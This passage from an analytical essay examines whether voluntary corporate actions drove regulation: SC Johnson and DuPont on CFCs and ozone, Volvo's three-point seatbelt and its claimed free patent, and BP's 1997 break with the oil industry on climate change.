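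It is even harder to credit SC Johnson with the ban itself. The task force's report reflected what its members knew on 15 May 1975, a month before the company's announcement, and it already contained the plan that the agencies broadly followed, which was to wait for the Academy's report and then restrict CFCs by 1978. The CPSC's refusal in July shows that the company's example did not persuade it, and it changed its mind only after the Academy reported. In the foreword to its environmental impact statement (Hoffmann and Klauder, in *Fluorocarbons*), the FDA justified the ban by citing the risk that the Academy had confirmed and the "negligible benefit" of sprays that were mainly a convenience. It did not mention any company's example.

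SC Johnson may still have made the ban easier to adopt. On the day the ban began, the EPA told consumers they might not notice any difference, because many producers had already switched. That fits Lyon's argument that a voluntary withdrawal shows regulators how cheaply an industry can comply. But officials had other evidence of this, since the task force had found acceptable alternative propellants for many uses before the company announced its withdrawal. SC Johnson also seems to have appealed to its industry and customers rather than to legislators, as its history mentions no request for a law. The company probably led some rival brands to switch sooner, but the ban would very likely have come without it.

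### One use in a few countries

The ban covered only aerosols, and it exempted some medical inhalers, contraceptive foams, aircraft maintenance products and a few other sprays. It did not affect refrigerators, air conditioners, plastic foams or solvents. Aerosols had been the obvious first target because they used about half of American CFC production and released it immediately, and because people could manage without them. In October 1980 the EPA announced a plan to freeze emissions from other uses, but it never completed the rule. Maxwell and Briscoe note that public and media interest had faded once CFCs were gone from spray cans. A visible partial remedy had reduced demand for a complete one, much as the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues would lead one to expect.

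Few other governments went as far. Nangle lists Belgium, Canada, Norway and Sweden as having banned CFC propellants. The European Economic Community agreed only to a 30 percent cut from 1976 levels and no new production capacity. European producers such as ICI and Atochem kept selling CFCs for aerosols, and in 1979 and 1980 CFCs were still the leading propellant in Western Europe. Companies outside the United States were still using CFCs in sprays in March 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

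Maxwell and Briscoe found that the loss of the aerosol market squeezed DuPont's margins, and that by the mid-1980s growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the CFCs removed by the American ban. World production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 peaked at over 700 million kilograms in 1974, then declined for several years. By 1986 it had nearly returned to its peak. The following year, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit production for every use.

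## DuPont's 1988 commitment to stop making CFCs

DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, announced on 24 March 1988 that it would stop making them. Six months earlier, governments had agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production and consumption by the end of the century. The announcement came too late to cause the treaty, but it may have helped to tighten it. In London in June 1990, governments replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out.

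### From the 1975 pledge to the London amendments

On 30 June 1975, thirteen days after SC Johnson gave up CFC sprays, DuPont ran an advertisement in the *New York Times*. It promised to stop producing any fluorocarbon that "reputable evidence" showed to be a health hazard through ozone loss, according to *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace briefing hostile to the company. The pledge didn't specify how much ozone loss would count or name an outside judge of the evidence, so DuPont would decide when the condition was met. Meanwhile, the company asked Congress and the agencies to wait two or three years for more research. Maxwell and Briscoe quote its warning that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

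DuPont paid for some of that research, starting before anyone had linked CFCs to ozone depletion. In 1972 it invited other manufacturers to investigate what the gases might do to plants and animals. Nineteen companies then formed a joint programme that eventually spent at least $20 million (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*).

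When the EPA proposed in 1980 to limit the remaining uses of CFCs, DuPont helped form the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users. The pressure for regulation soon eased. National Academy of Sciences reports in 1982 and 1983 put the expected ozone loss at 2 to 4 percent, far below earlier estimates, and the Reagan administration did not want new rules. DuPont had spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, but it now stopped funding that work.

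In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole, which no model had predicted. A year later two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario. The company concluded that production should not rise above its existing level, and in September 1986 it publicly supported international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe call this decision the critical moment in the controversy.

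Benedick (2005), who had negotiated for the United States, told the Senate that the European Community opposed controls largely on the basis of data and arguments from three companies, ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in Germany. The treaty that governments adopted on 16 September 1987 was a compromise. It froze CFCs at 1986 levels, then required a cut of 20 percent by 1994 and a further 30 percent by 1999. DuPont had wanted 20 to 30 years for a transition to other chemicals, but it supported the treaty.

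On 22 February 1988 three senators challenged DuPont to honour its 1975 pledge. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that the pledge still stood but that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* reported. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists assembled by NASA, reported that ozone over much of the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent since 1969, and by up to 6 percent in winter. Earlier models had predicted losses only in the long term.

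McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. As soon as the report was public, he and Steed recommended that DuPont curtail production. Senior managers agreed within a week, and Heckert wrote to the senators again on 24 March to announce "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of the most damaging CFCs. He gave no end date, but later that year Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division, set a goal of the turn of the century.

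### What CFCs were worth to DuPont

In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. By 1988 it was selling about $600 million of CFCs a year, according to the Los Angeles Times, but Falkner notes that they brought in only 2 percent of its revenue in 1987. Hoechst had even less at stake, about 0.5 percent of its turnover.

The American aerosol ban had also made CFCs a poor business. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and other American producers lost 20 percent of the global market because of the ban. They had more production capacity than they could use, which made it hard for any of them to raise prices. After inflation, CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give its large customers substantial discounts. The ban had left DuPont's European rivals free to keep their aerosol customers, which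 helps explain why DuPont preferred a treaty to a stricter American law, and why its support depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage.

The likely replacements were HCFCs, which contain chlorine but do much less damage to ozone than CFCs, and HFCs, which contain no chlorine. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the industry expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs. According to Andersen and colleagues, a group of experts convened by the EPA in 1987 estimated that substitutes would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 per kilogram. Even at five to ten times that price, each kilogram of substitute would have added only about $5 to $16 to the cost of a new refrigerator.

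But manufacturers had no reason to pay even that while CFCs were legal and plentiful. Heckert later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" because they cost more. A legal limit on CFCs would create a market for the substitutes, but few companies could supply it, since making them required difficult processes and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Small producers, especially in developing countries, stood to lose the most. This was an unusual way of raising rivals' costs, because DuPont also expected to sell its customers the substitutes they would need to comply with the law.

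CFCs were still profitable in 1988. Production of the two main CFCs had risen 12.6 percent in 1987, according to US trade figures in the Los Angeles Times article *Europeans OK Pact to Limit Ozone-Destroying Chemicals*. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*, a chemical analyst said DuPont's profits from CFCs had risen by half that year. The EPA expected the treaty to cause shortages that would earn the five American producers about $7 billion. Phasing out CFCs by about 2000, rather than immediately, allowed DuPont to keep its share of that money and sell into a rising market while it developed replacements.

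DuPont also took a risk, because it did not yet know whether the replacements would work. Its main hope for refrigeration, HFC-134a, faced at least five years of safety tests. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that DuPont had recently lost a promising solvent after tests showed that it was highly toxic to laboratory animals. SC Johnson could switch to propellants that the industry had used for decades, whereas DuPont was giving up an established product for one that might fail. With revenue of roughly $30 billion, however, DuPont could survive the loss.

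### Science, profit and the 1975 promise

Glas said in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* that the company's position had evolved with the best available scientific information. Another DuPont official, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. The dates partly support their account, since DuPont refused a phase-out eleven days before the panel reported and accepted one nine days afterwards.

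Those dates do not explain the 1986 change, when scientists were still arguing about the cause of the ozone hole. Maxwell and Briscoe believe that DuPont had already decided by then that its future lay in substitutes, and that the 1988 announcement only sped up the change. In 1986, Steed and the director of the Alliance thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. In March 1988, DuPont's managers also realised that the panel's findings would soon bring the legal deadlines forward.

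This evidence comes partly from DuPont officials' own recollections, so it is weaker than minutes from the time. But it is consistent with Bedsole's testimony. If the company had settled the commercial question in 1986, its executives had little reason to discuss it again during one week in March 1988.

Ethics and strategy are hard to separate in this case. DuPont had made a public promise about health, and the senators' letter embarrassed a company that was proud of its environmental reputation. DuPont officials denied that the letter had influenced them, but when they visited senators to explain the new policy, they left out Robert Stafford, who had instigated the letter. DuPont kept its promise, but only when it chose to, and it continued to sell CFCs for years afterwards. Its conduct is consistent with taking the danger seriously but putting shareholders first, and so acting only when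 a phase-out had become compatible with their interests.

Falkner also doubts that science alone explains the decision. He considers the panel's report inconclusive and argues that it required no particular policy. DuPont could have defended the Montreal limits as a reasonable compromise, as most of its customers did. He also gives those customers a larger role, because a phase-out could go no faster than they could change their products. Carmakers, for example, jointly announced that they would adopt HFC-134a as soon as it was available, before it had regulatory approval. According to Andersen and colleagues, this gave chemical companies the confidence to invest in it long before the treaty would have required them to. DuPont needed such promises because it had no reason to build plants without committed buyers.

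### The patent explanation

The original CFC patents expired in the 1940s, which rules out the popular explanation that DuPont abandoned CFCs because its patents were about to expire. General Motors, DuPont's partner in developing CFCs, patented them around 1929, and American patents then lasted 17 years. By the 1980s five American companies and several European ones were making the same chemicals. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patent expiry had not influenced them. Andersen and colleagues describe a version of the story spread by people who denied the ozone problem altogether, and who accused chemical companies of inventing ozone depletion to replace products whose patents were expiring.

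A weaker claim about patents is more plausible. The *Du Pont* briefing quotes Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), as saying in 1990 that the industry had supported the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs and new compounds would be more profitable. Competition did help keep the price of unpatented CFCs low, and companies could patent new ways of making the replacements. But DuPont had lacked patent protection for about forty years, so that lack cannot explain why it changed course in 1986 or 1988.

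### How rival producers reacted

DuPont supported limits in 1986, but producers in Europe did not quickly follow. DuPont's competitors suspected that it had made a breakthrough in substitutes, and they accepted a ceiling on world production only if it left room for growth. Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended in September 1987, then joined the other large producers in declaring support.

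Rival producers reacted faster to the 1988 announcement, though not always with a commitment of their own. A week later, a British minister told Parliament that ICI had recently reaffirmed that it would develop alternatives and was planning a rapid increase in investment (Hansard, *HC Deb 31 March 1988 vol 130 c713W*, 1988). In early April, Mike Harris of ICI played down DuPont's decision, saying it had long been clear that the most damaging CFCs would eventually disappear. By July, an opposition politician complained that ICI was "fighting desperately to catch up with Du Pont" (Hansard, *HC Deb 12 July 1988 vol 137 cc314-35*, 1988).

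By August 1988, the American producers Pennwalt and Allied-Signal had followed DuPont in announcing that they would leave the CFC business, but they gave no date. Atochem set up a joint research programme on substitutes with Allied-Signal, but in 1990 Atochem and ICI still favoured a more cautious phase-out.

Hoechst eventually went further than DuPont. In December 1988, after a German parliamentary commission called for a 95 percent cut, the company endorsed an eventual phase-out. In April 1989 it announced it would stop production by 1995, and Solvay, the only other German producer, adopted the same target. Hoechst stopped production in 1994, before any other chemical company.

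It is hard to say how many of these companies were following DuPont, since they had all seen the same scientific report and faced the same treaty. Malloy, a DuPont vice-president, had argued inside the company that other producers would announce their withdrawal if DuPont did not, and he wanted DuPont to get most of the credit. He may have exaggerated to win the argument, but Harris's remark suggests that at least one rival also expected CFCs to disappear. Joseph McGuire of the Air Conditioning and Refrigeration Institute, however, told The Christian Science Monitor that he suspected other companies would fill the gap if DuPont left. Without the treaty they could have done so freely, since DuPont supplied only about a quarter of the world's CFCs.

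### Did the commitment tighten the treaty?

Lyon's remark that observers credited DuPont with the stricter international limits fits the sequence of events. EPA head Lee Thomas greeted the announcement as "an unmistakable signal" that substitutes could soon be available. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that in September 1988 he first called for a complete phase-out, which went beyond the treaty. Falkner argues that DuPont made tougher rules politically possible by breaking with the rest of the industry. Until then, producers and users had maintained that a total phase-out was not feasible.

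Thomas treated the announcement as the kind of signal in Denicolò's model, but DuPont stood to profit from stricter limits, so the announcement alone was weak evidence. DuPont's spending on substitutes was better evidence. It budgeted over $30 million for them in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, and in September 1988 it announced that it would produce HFC-134a commercially in Texas from 1990.

Governments also had reasons to act that did not depend on DuPont. The Montreal Protocol already required a review in 1990, and Congress was considering stricter limits when DuPont made its announcement. In June 1988 the British government's scientific advisers warned that CFC emissions might have to be phased out. An international conference in Toronto that month called for their near-complete elimination by 2000. The scientists, the politicians and DuPont could each have been responding independently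 to the evidence of ozone loss.

In Europe, DuPont's influence was at most indirect. On 2 March 1989 the European Community's environment ministers agreed to end the use of the CFCs covered by the treaty by 2000. They had expected to settle for an 85 percent cut, according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. Europeans to Ban Gases Destroying Ozone Layer*. The next day President Bush announced the same deadline for the United States, provided that safe substitutes were available. Falkner gives Germany much of the credit for the European decision and says Hoechst followed DuPont's lead in 1988. But Hoechst also faced a Greenpeace campaign and the parliamentary commission's demand for a 95 percent cut, and either could have been enough to persuade it without DuPont's example.

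DuPont may even have delayed the final deadline. At the London meeting in June 1990, the European Community proposed phasing out CFCs by 1997, while the United States and Japan preferred 2000. Hoechst was ready for an earlier date, but DuPont doubted it could phase them out by 1997. Governments settled on 2000, which was already DuPont's target.

DuPont became willing to move faster as its substitutes came closer to market. In 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the legal timetable. That October the company moved its own deadline for CFCs to 1996, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* reported. New measurements had shown that ozone was disappearing faster than scientists expected, which may also have influenced the company. In November 1992, governments meeting in Copenhagen agreed to eliminate most CFCs by 1996.

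DuPont probably brought forward a phase-out that governments would have adopted anyway, though there is no good way to estimate by how much. Its 1986 support for international limits is more likely to have changed the outcome. It broke the industry's united opposition a year before the treaty existed, when governments had no agreed limits to tighten.

### How the market and the law moved past DuPont

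DuPont had hoped that customers would move from its old chemicals to its new ones, but the electronics industry did not wait for them. It cleaned circuit boards with a solvent called CFC-113, the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. In January 1988, two months before DuPont's announcement, the telephone company AT&T revealed a water-based cleaning method that worked as well as CFC-113. Other firms changed their manufacturing so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992. An environmental manager at one electronics company told Maxwell and Briscoe that a ban was bound to come and that his industry preferred "moving at our own pace".

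European aerosol makers also turned down the chemical industry's replacements, including an HCFC that required few changes to their factories. Companies such as SC Johnson chose propellants that did not harm ozone and advertised the fact. The rest of the industry soon switched to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs.

Congress made the transition less profitable than DuPont had hoped. It taxed CFCs at the urging of environmental groups, which captured some of the windfall that producers would otherwise have earned from the shortage. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 also restricted HCFCs and set an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute then in production. DuPont had planned to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs. It argued that even the threat of regulation would discourage investment and keep customers on CFCs longer.

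DuPont had more success defending HCFCs internationally. The London agreement set only a voluntary goal of ending their use by 2040, or by 2020 if possible. Governments made the limits binding in 1992, but the United States secured extra time for air conditioners in large buildings. HFCs remained unrestricted under the treaty for longer because they do not destroy ozone. But they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty to restrict them.

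DuPont did best in refrigeration and air conditioning, where manufacturers had long relied on chemical companies for technical help, but even there it lost part of the market. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons instead of CFCs or HFCs. Larger German manufacturers first attacked the technology and then adopted it, and by 1996 hydrocarbon refrigerators had 90 percent of the German household market. Safety rules effectively kept them out of the United States.

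DuPont was leaving CFCs too quickly for American carmakers. The company planned to end production in 1994, but about 140 million cars on American roads had air conditioners that needed CFC refrigerant. The government had been helping to speed up the phase-out, but it asked DuPont to continue production for another year.

By 2017, only about 15 percent of the applications that had once used ozone-depleting chemicals had moved to HFCs, according to Andersen and colleagues. In the rest, users had switched to different technologies, contained the chemicals better or done without them.

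## Volvo's three-point seatbelt and its open patent

Volvo, the Swedish carmaker, is known for sharing a useful invention, whereas SC Johnson and DuPont each stopped selling a harmful product. In 1959 Volvo began fitting a new seatbelt that held both the chest and the hips, and according to a popular story it let every competitor copy the patented design for free. Nearly every car in the world now has this kind of belt. The invention and the patent are well documented, but the evidence for the free licence is much weaker.

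### How the belt works

When a car stops suddenly in a crash, the people in it keep moving at the car's original speed. A belt has to stop them by pressing on strong bones rather than soft organs. Nils Bohlin, an engineer who had worked on ejector seats before he joined Volvo in 1958, did this with a single strap. It runs from a mounting behind one shoulder, across the chest, to a buckle beside the opposite hip, where it passes through a loop and returns across the hips to the floor on the side where it started. The wearer can fasten it with one hand.

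All three of the belt's anchor points are on the car's body or floor. Bohlin explained in his American patent, *Safety belt*, that earlier combined belts put much of the load on the seat's backrest. Even in a slow collision, the backrest could bend forward or the whole seat could come loose. Those belts also pressed down on the spine.

The low buckle keeps the hip strap over the pelvis. If the buckle sits higher or hangs on a length of webbing, the strap can ride up into the abdomen as the wearer slides under it, which engineers call submarining.

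The simpler belts of the 1950s had other faults. According to Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin*, a lap belt left the head and chest free to fly forward, and its buckle sat over the stomach, where it could injure internal organs in a high-speed crash. A diagonal belt held the chest but not the hips. Bohlin (1977) recalled in *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt* that Volvo had offered diagonal belts since 1957 and soon found accidents in which a door burst open and the belted occupant was thrown out.

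### The forerunners

The idea of combining a chest strap with a hip strap predates Bohlin, who pointed out that a Frenchman named Leveau had patented such a harness in 1903. Two American former airmen, Roger Griswold and Hugh De Haven, applied for a patent on a three-point belt in 1951 and received it in 1955. According to Volvo's *A Celebration of Self-Evident Safety* (1999), their belt formed a Y with the buckle over the abdomen, where it injured the organs it should have protected. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* reports that Sweden's patent office was unsure whether Bohlin's belt was new, since a three-point belt already existed.

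Swedish work on car belts began at Vattenfall, the state power company. Travel accidents among its staff rose sharply between 1953 and 1954, so it asked the manufacturers of its vehicles about fitting belts. According to Vattenfall, the manufacturers showed little interest and argued that belts would make motorists think driving was dangerous. Two of the company's engineers, Bengt Odelgard and Per-Olof Weman, then designed a diagonal belt and tested it partly by dropping cars with dummies inside from a crane.

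Vattenfall started fitting belts in 1956. Its medical adviser, a surgeon named Stig Lindgren, knew Volvo's new chief executive, Gunnar Engellau, and suggested the idea to him. *The Seat Belt* (Andreasson and Baeckstroem, 2000) reports that in 1959 Vattenfall considered its work complete and left industry to develop the three-point belt. The first organisation in this story to act voluntarily was therefore a customer with nothing to gain from selling cars.

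### Did Volvo give the patent away?

Volvo applied for a Swedish patent on 29 August 1958 and an American one on 17 August 1959. The American patent, number 3,043,625, was issued to Volvo on 10 July 1962. Some retellings get the patent history wrong. For example, Iowa's transport department wrote that Volvo didn't patent the belt (Iowa DOT, 2024).

Others, including Berg (2022) in *Sixty years of Volvo's seatbelt patent*, call it an "open patent". The American patent is an ordinary one, and its text doesn't offer free use. If Volvo waived its rights, it did so elsewhere, and the accounts disagree about when. According to Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo* (2009), the company made the patent available to all carmakers "immediately", whereas Lemelson-MIT dates the decision to about 1963.

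The best-known evidence is a quotation saying Volvo decided that the belt "had more value as a free life saving tool than something to profit from". The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction traced these words to an article by the British car dealer Arnold Clark, which was online by August 2013 and is now published as *Why Volvo gave away the patent for their most important invention* (2024). The words are the dealer's own summary. The same article quotes a Volvo managing director who called the decision "visionary", but Carsales identifies him as the head of Volvo's Australian subsidiary, speaking decades after the decision.

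Earlier accounts from Volvo don't mention a free licence. Bohlin's 1977 history omits it, as does Bohlin (1981), in *Refinements of Restraint System Design*, although the second describes at length how Volvo influenced other manufacturers. Volvo's five press documents for the belt's fortieth anniversary don't mention one either. One of them, Volvo (1999), calls the belt "patented" and claims that there is a little bit of Volvo in every car, which would have been a natural place to mention a free licence.

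Truth or Fiction concluded that the story was well documented, but everything it cites for the free licence dates from 2009 or later. It cites no licence, company announcement or rival's account from the 1960s.

The silence about licensing does not disprove the story. Bohlin was writing for crash researchers, who had little reason to care about it. Volvo may also have simply never charged or sued anyone, which would leave few records. These gaps are what Collier calls straws in the wind, weak evidence that cannot settle the question, and a single 1960 letter to another carmaker would outweigh them all. For now, the patent is documented, but the waiver is a claim that Volvo and others have repeated since at least 2009.

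How much Volvo gave up is just as uncertain. Its patent covered one arrangement of the straps, and competitors had others. The Swedish belt maker Klippan patented its own three-point belt in 1961. It lost the patent in 1965, when a competitor showed that Saab's rally cars had used three-point belts before Klippan applied, according to Autoliv's *Why not to wear a seatbelt?*. Volvo also had a commercial reason to want its belt widely known, since Engellau had already decided to build the company's image around safety, as Volvo's *Acclaim and Awards for Bohlin's Belt* (1999) explains.

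### Slow imitation in Sweden

Other carmakers were slow to adopt the three-point belt even though they could use it for free, which suggests that royalties weren't the main obstacle. Swedes took to seatbelts early, and more than three-quarters of new cars there had some kind of belt by 1961, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, an account by the German patent office (DPMA). But Bohlin reports that until the mid-1960s most of these were diagonal belts, and three-point belts were found almost only in Volvos.

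Klippan moved to a Y-shaped three-point belt in the early 1960s and to Volvo's arrangement in 1964. Bohlin says many manufacturers preferred the Y shape because it was easier to install and market. He blames the Y shape for the abdominal injuries that researchers later found among people wearing three-point belts. Manufacturers seem to have failed to adopt the better design sooner more because they were unaware of it or indifferent to it than because of the patent.

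Swedish regulation then removed most of the alternatives. In July 1966, rules barred diagonal belts from seats next to a door, discontinued harnesses with two shoulder straps and in practice excluded the Y-shaped belt. From the 1969 model year, Sweden required three-point belts in front seats, ten years after Volvo made them standard there. Bohlin says the 1966 rules adopted much of Volvo's thinking from 1959. He was describing his own employer's influence, but the Swedish rules do match Volvo's design closely.

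A free licence would have mattered more at this point than in 1959. Once the law had ruled out the other designs, a patent holder could have charged royalties to every carmaker selling in Sweden. Regulators might also have hesitated to require a design that one company controlled.

### The 28,000 accidents

Volvo began selling three-point belts in the United States in 1963. Bohlin and Bertil Aldman, who ran Sweden's belt testing, toured the country lecturing to a car industry and public that were equally hostile. Americans had already turned down belts at least twice. Volvo's *For the Benefit of Mankind* (1999) reports that one manufacturer offered them as an option in 1953 without success, and that a second attempt also failed a few years later, around the time of Ford's 1956 safety campaign.

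The lecturers lacked evidence from real crashes. Bohlin (1967) supplied it in *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases*, which analysed a year of accidents involving Volvos in Sweden, mainly two models, with 37,511 people in the front seats. Almost all the cars had three-point belts, but people were using only 26 percent of them, which implies roughly 9,750 belted occupants. Unbelted people died at all speeds, including very low ones, but no belted person died in a crash below 60 miles per hour. The belt reduced injuries by 0 to 90 percent, depending on speed and type of injury, and completely prevented people from being thrown out of the car.

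The study had several weaknesses. According to *A Statistical Traffic Accident Analysis* (Asberg, Bohlin and colleagues, 1973), Volvo employees at dealerships collected the data when customers brought in damaged cars still under guarantee, and relied partly on interviews with those customers. Bohlin later acknowledged that customers had probably failed to mention many slight injuries. When Volvo recorded every bruise in a smaller study in 1973, the average reduction was 32 percent, compared with 50 percent or more in 1967.

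People also chose whether to wear the belt, and those who did may have been more careful drivers. Comparing crashes at similar speeds removes some of this bias. But older people wore belts more often and are easier to injure, so age probably made the belt look less effective than it was.

A more awkward problem for American regulators was that the study compared people wearing three-point belts with people wearing no belt, so it could not show how much the shoulder strap added to a lap belt. A Dutch road-safety institute compared three-point and lap belts in 1976 and found no difference large enough to justify preferring either. Bohlin replied that many European three-point belts had a poor Y-shaped design and that the Dutch study contained too few serious injuries to compare. His reply is reasonable, but it relies on Volvo's data about its own belt.

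### The American rules

The first federal standard, which took effect in January 1968, required belts for forward-facing seats, with shoulder straps for the driver and the outer front passenger. Bohlin wrote in 1977 that, as far as he understood, his study had played a "decisive role" in whether the shoulder strap would stay in that standard. By his account, then, regulators had already proposed the requirement and the study helped them keep it.

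William Haddon, who ran the new federal safety agency, had long wanted three-point belts, and Volvo's 1999 account describes the report as a tool in his fight with the industry. But Congress had decided to create the agency in 1966, after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* made carmakers fear lawsuits and large fines. *Research at the Road Research Laboratory into the Protection of Car Occupants* (Neilson, 1967) reported that the British laboratory had also concluded from its own experiments that belts restraining the upper body were likely to be the most effective protection. Volvo's report strengthened a case regulators were already making. Volvo also stood to gain from the outcome, because it was already paying for shoulder straps in every car it sold in America and its rivals were not.

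The 1968 standard didn't require Bohlin's single strap. American manufacturers generally met it with a separate shoulder strap, which people could leave unfastened while using the lap belt. Regulators didn't require a combined belt in the front seats until the 1974 model year, or in the outer rear seats until about 1990. Volvo's American patent ran until 1979, so for around five years the company could in theory have claimed royalties on a very large number of cars.

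Most Americans did not wear the seatbelts in their cars. *Lap-Shoulder Restraint Effectiveness in The United States* (1971), a search of General Motors' crash files, found 160 cases in which someone had worn both lap and shoulder belts. Of those wearers, 99 percent had minor injuries or none, but few occupants wore both belts. In 1978 federal observers found that only 18.5 percent of motorists in cars with belts had fastened them. Among Volvo drivers the figure was 44.6 percent, perhaps because the belts were more comfortable, or because cautious people bought Volvos.

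### Making people wear them

Bohlin treated a belt's total benefit as the share of people who wear it multiplied by the share of injuries it prevents when worn. In his 1974–76 data, the second share was 68 percent for serious injuries. At that rate, a belt prevents about 13 percent of all serious injuries if 18.5 percent of people wear it, and about 65 percent if 95 percent do. This assumes that wearers and non-wearers have similar crashes. Once cars had good belts, getting more people to wear them could prevent far more injuries than improving the design.

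The Australian state of Victoria made wearing seatbelts compulsory in 1970, having previously required only that cars have them. Fatal accidents fell by 18 percent in the first year, according to Carsales, although a comparison of two years can't separate the law's effect from that of other changes. Volvo credits Bohlin's study with bringing the law about, and Bohlin thought it decisive, but neither cites an Australian official who said so.

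Better equipment had increased seatbelt use in Sweden before wearing a belt became compulsory in January 1975. Volvo found that self-retracting belts raised use by about 25 percent and that a "fasten seat belt" reminder raised it by 64 percent. By the time the law took effect, about 70 percent of front-seat occupants of recent Volvos were wearing belts. The law raised this to about 95 percent. In Volvo's accident data, serious injuries to drivers fell by 45 percent. The official analysis, which covered all cars and counted deaths, found a fall of only about 12 percent. Bohlin attributed the modest national result to Sweden's unusually high belt use before the law.

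Germany offers a cleaner test because it required belts and their use years before it penalized drivers for not wearing them. New cars had to have belts from January 1974, and wearing them became compulsory in 1976, but there was no fine until August 1984, when the government introduced one of 40 marks. Belt use then rose from around 60 percent to over 90 percent, according to the German patent office. The belt had not changed, the accident studies were years old, and any patent concession dated from two decades earlier. Bohlin's formula implies that the fine alone raised the share of serious injuries prevented from about 41 percent to 61 percent.

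Mandates therefore did most to spread the belt and get people to wear it. The accident data came second, since they gave officials in at least two countries an argument they wanted. Volvo made those data possible by fitting the belt as standard in thousands of cars whose owners had not asked for it. The free patent probably did least, because manufacturers were in no hurry to copy the belt until the law required it. At most, it removed a charge that might have slowed adoption later.

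### The 180 km/h speed cap

In March 2019 Volvo announced that it would limit all its new cars to 180 km/h (112 mph) from 2020, another safety measure that no law required. Volvo Cars' *Safety is in our DNA* states that the aims were to reduce the risks of high-speed driving and start a wider conversation about speeding.

Renault followed in April 2021, when it said it would limit new Renault and Dacia models to the same speed. BMW, Mercedes and Audi did not adopt the cap. Unlike the seatbelt, the speed cap takes away something some buyers pay for. Renault and Dacia mostly sell family cars and had few such buyers to lose, while the German makers have many, particularly in Germany, where long stretches of motorway have no speed limit.

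No major car market has written Volvo's speed cap into law. The European Union passed a law on speed in 2019, but the system it requires in new cars only warns or assists drivers, who can override it. The European Commission had proposed that system in May 2018, ten months before Volvo's announcement.

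## BP's 1997 break with the oil industry on climate change

Volvo's seatbelt made cars safer without reducing sales. British Petroleum (BP) had a harder problem, because most of the harm from oil comes from customers burning it. On 19 May 1997, its chief executive, John Browne, said at Stanford University that it was time to act on climate change. Oil companies had long argued that the science was too uncertain. "He's out of the church," one industry figure said of Browne in the Los Angeles Times article *Oil Executive Breaks With Industry*.

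### What Browne conceded and promised

In *Climate Change Speech*, Browne (1997) accepted that leading scientists had reached an "effective consensus" that people were having a discernible influence on the climate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on climate, had reached the same conclusion about a year and a half earlier. Browne wanted BP to take precautions because it could no longer dismiss the possibility of human influence, though he didn't say the matter was settled.

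He promised that BP would control its own emissions, pay for research, join projects to cut emissions abroad, develop alternative energy and take part in the policy debate. He also set a goal of $1 billion in solar sales within a decade, and said BP aimed to stop flaring (burning off unwanted gas) except in emergencies. But he gave no figure or date for cutting emissions and offered no limit on oil and gas production. Alternative energy would be "additional" to oil and gas. He expected world oil demand to rise from 73 million barrels a day to more than 85 million in ten years, and said this growth would be very profitable for efficient companies.

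By Browne's figures, BP's operations released about 9 million tonnes of carbon a year, and its operations and the products it sold together released about 95 million. BP's later target of a 10 percent cut in operating emissions would therefore reduce the total by only about 1 percent.

### The lobby BP had left

BP had already left the Global Climate Coalition, an American lobby that manufacturers had set up in 1989 to oppose mandatory cuts in emissions. The coalition argued that the science was uncertain, that cuts would damage the economy and that developing countries would also have to make cuts. Brulle (2022) found in *Advocating inaction* that membership peaked at 79 organisations in 1991. On average, 45 percent of members came from electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries, and only 15 percent came from oil and gas.

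Brulle dates BP's exit to October 1996, although other accounts put it in 1997 or 1998. BP gave up little by leaving. In 1994 companies paid dues of $2,500 to $10,000, and BP was a junior member with no board seat. The coalition's scientific argument was also collapsing. In December 1995 its own scientists had told it that nearly all the arguments against human-caused warming were false.

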